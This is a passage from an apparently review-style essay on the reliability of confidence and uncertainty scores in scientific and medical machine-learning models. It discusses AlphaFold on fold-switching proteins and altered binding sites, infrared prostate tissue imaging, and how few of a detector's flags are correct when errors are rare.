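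Results elsewhere are more encouraging. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found that abstention still helped after a change in image resolution, for images of both the larynx and the digestive tract. But the evidence is thin. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, concludes that no one has established an effective method for detecting shifts in biosignals, and that existing tests use artificial shifts. Only 18.8% of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* had tested their models on outside data. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* compared uncertainty with error in models of radiotherapy outcomes, but all its patients came from one institution.

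Existing records also limit the conclusions. The patients, equipment and treatment all change when a model moves to another hospital, so researchers cannot tell which change caused a drop in performance. The records also cannot show what doctors would have done with a warning. *Cone-beam CT-based synthetic CT generation for adaptive radiotherapy*, a review of models that improve the scans used to plan radiotherapy, recommends at least a "locked" validation, in which researchers test an unchanged model on patients from an independent centre. A prospective study can also fix the score and its threshold before the patients arrive and record how staff respond to each warning. It would need a comparison group without warnings to test whether they improve care.

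### Proteins with two folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences in other organisms. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted local structure will match an experimental one. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* treats values above 90 as very high confidence and values from 70 to 90 as moderate to high.

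AlphaFold's predictions are very good for most proteins. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that they were accurate enough to help solve 208 of 215 crystal structures that methods based on earlier models had probably failed to solve. Proteins that switch between two folds are a harder test, because both folds are correct and known from experiments.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 proteins that switch between two folds. Across more than 280,000 predictions, AlphaFold found both folds for only 32 of the proteins, even though most of the structures were probably in its training data. It succeeded for one of seven other proteins that were outside the training data.

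Selecting predictions by confidence made the results worse for AF-cluster, a method that varies the related sequences given to AlphaFold 2 to get more diverse predictions. AF-cluster found the less commonly predicted fold for 18 proteins, but only seven of these successes were among its high-quality predictions. About 30% of all its predictions matched neither experimental fold, compared with nearly 70% of the highest-ranked ones.

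A low confidence score for a fold could be reasonable if the protein rarely adopts it. High confidence in a shape that matches neither fold is harder to justify, although a protein may have real states that no experiment has captured. Chakravarty and colleagues compared predictions for one enzyme with its four known states. About 53% of the predictions matched none of the four, but nearly all of those had low confidence scores (pLDDT below 70).

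They attribute many of the errors to memorized structures. When they gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of one end of the bacterial protein RfaH, it predicted a bundle of helices in all 25 attempts, but in the laboratory this fragment forms a sheet when it is on its own. The helical form occurs when the fragment is part of the whole protein, and that structure was probably in the training data. The January 2026 review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that newer models still often predict alternative folds poorly.

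Tests against known structures are less informative about low-confidence predictions. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* looked for experimental structures of 551 human proteins whose predictions included a long, realistic-looking region with low confidence. Only 35 had an experimental structure that covered much of that region. Some of the predictions were mostly correct. Proteins that are easier to study experimentally tend to be the ones AlphaFold predicts confidently, so the available structures are not a random sample of its predictions.

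### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Newer models also predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the binding site so that the molecule should no longer fit, replacing the amino acids that touch it with tiny ones, bulky ones or ones with opposite properties. In their main example, all four models still put the molecule in its old position after the swap to opposite amino acids, so the models' agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

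The researchers repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes of a protein and a small molecule. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, the model placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the unaltered complexes. After the changes, it still put the molecule in its original position in 42% to 52% of cases.

Some of these predictions may be right. No experiment established where the molecules would go, so the researchers relied on physical reasoning and, for a few systems, on simulations. In simulations of the main example, the molecule was bound 61% of the time at the natural site and 42% of the time after the change to tiny amino acids. It was never bound after the changes to bulky or opposite amino acids. Those two changes therefore give stronger evidence of confident errors, though only for the simulated systems.

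Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, changed up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing replacements likely to destroy the fold. With 20% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3's overall confidence score still averaged 0.62, above the usual cutoff of 0.6 for a reliable prediction. Here too, no experiment confirmed what the altered proteins would do.

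For 100 unaltered proteins with known structures, the confidence score was more informative. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes of several chains. When AlphaFold 3 produced five candidate structures for a protein, the candidate with the highest score was the best one only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. Choosing the wrong candidate usually lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score can help identify which proteins the model predicts well, but it barely distinguishes between similar candidates for the same protein.

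Feldman and colleagues also found higher confidence when the training data contained a similar structure, and they suspect that the score partly measures familiarity. A posterior predictor should also be more certain near its data, so this alone isn't a fault. But an altered sequence can still look familiar. Masters and colleagues point out that a search for related proteins will probably return the same results after a few changes, so most of the model's input stays the same. AlphaFold's training data also consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins. An ideal reasoner limited to those data might have been overconfident too, in which case some of AlphaFold's errors here are shared errors.

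### Infrared images of tissue

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare estimate of avoidable error on real data by comparing two imaging methods. The researchers imaged the same slices of prostate tissue in infrared light and, after staining them with the usual dyes, in ordinary colour. Infrared images record the tissue's chemistry and should contain more information. The researchers trained the same type of network on each kind of image to detect tumours, with the stained slices as the clinical reference. Accuracy averaged 83.9% on stained images and only 76.4% on infrared ones over 15 random divisions of the patients into training and test groups.

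They then trained another network to translate infrared images into artificial stained ones. A classifier trained on the translations reached 83.2% accuracy. Each translation uses only the infrared image, so a predictor that sees only that image can be right about 83% of the time. By this estimate, at least 6.8 percentage points of the original model's error were avoidable, although the 95% confidence intervals of four to five points make the figure imprecise.

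The infrared network relied on a tile's overall chemical spectrum and largely ignored shapes. When the researchers reduced each image to its average and retrained, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point for infrared but by more than 20 points for stained tissue. Oh and colleagues attribute this to neural networks tending to learn the simplest useful pattern. The spectrum alone was enough to fit most of the training examples, so learning more would have improved the fit only slightly.

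They also tested 11 epistemic scores by rejecting the most uncertain images and measuring how well calibrated the model was on the rest. All 11 did worse on infrared images. They think this is because the network ignores shape, so an unusual arrangement of glands hardly changes its features, and scores based on those features stay low. They call the result "systematic overconfidence". The study covers one organ and one task, and its stained reference may favour models trained on stained images. Still, without the comparison with stained images, an accuracy of 76% might have seemed acceptable.

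### What a flag means when errors are rare

Studies like the newborn test use groups of similar size, but misleading inputs may be rare in practice. Suppose one input in 1,000 is misleading, and a detector flags 95% of misleading inputs and 5% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 misleading ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,090 flags would be correct.

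The detector is still useful for deciding which inputs people should check. A reviewer who looks only at flagged inputs checks 95% fewer of them and still sees 95 of the 100 misleading ones. But there are about 53 false alarms for every real problem, and a reviewer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may dismiss the real problem too. If reviewers also wrongly overrule the model on 2% of the false alarms, they create about 100 new errors, more than the 95 they could correct. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal input in 1,000.

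This example overstates how well current detectors perform. If the scores for normal and unusual inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75, as in the newborn test, catches only 24% of unusual inputs when it flags 5% of normal ones. If one input in 1,000 is misleading, about 0.5% of its flags are correct. To catch 95% of unusual inputs, it would have to flag about three quarters of normal ones.

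The false-alarm rate can also change when the system is used in a new setting. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a 2026 review, warns against assuming that one uncertainty threshold works everywhere. In the gesture study, uncertainty was near its maximum for everyone on the new equipment, so a threshold set on the old equipment could have sent almost every case to a reviewer. A hospital would therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own patients before deciding how many reviewers it needs.
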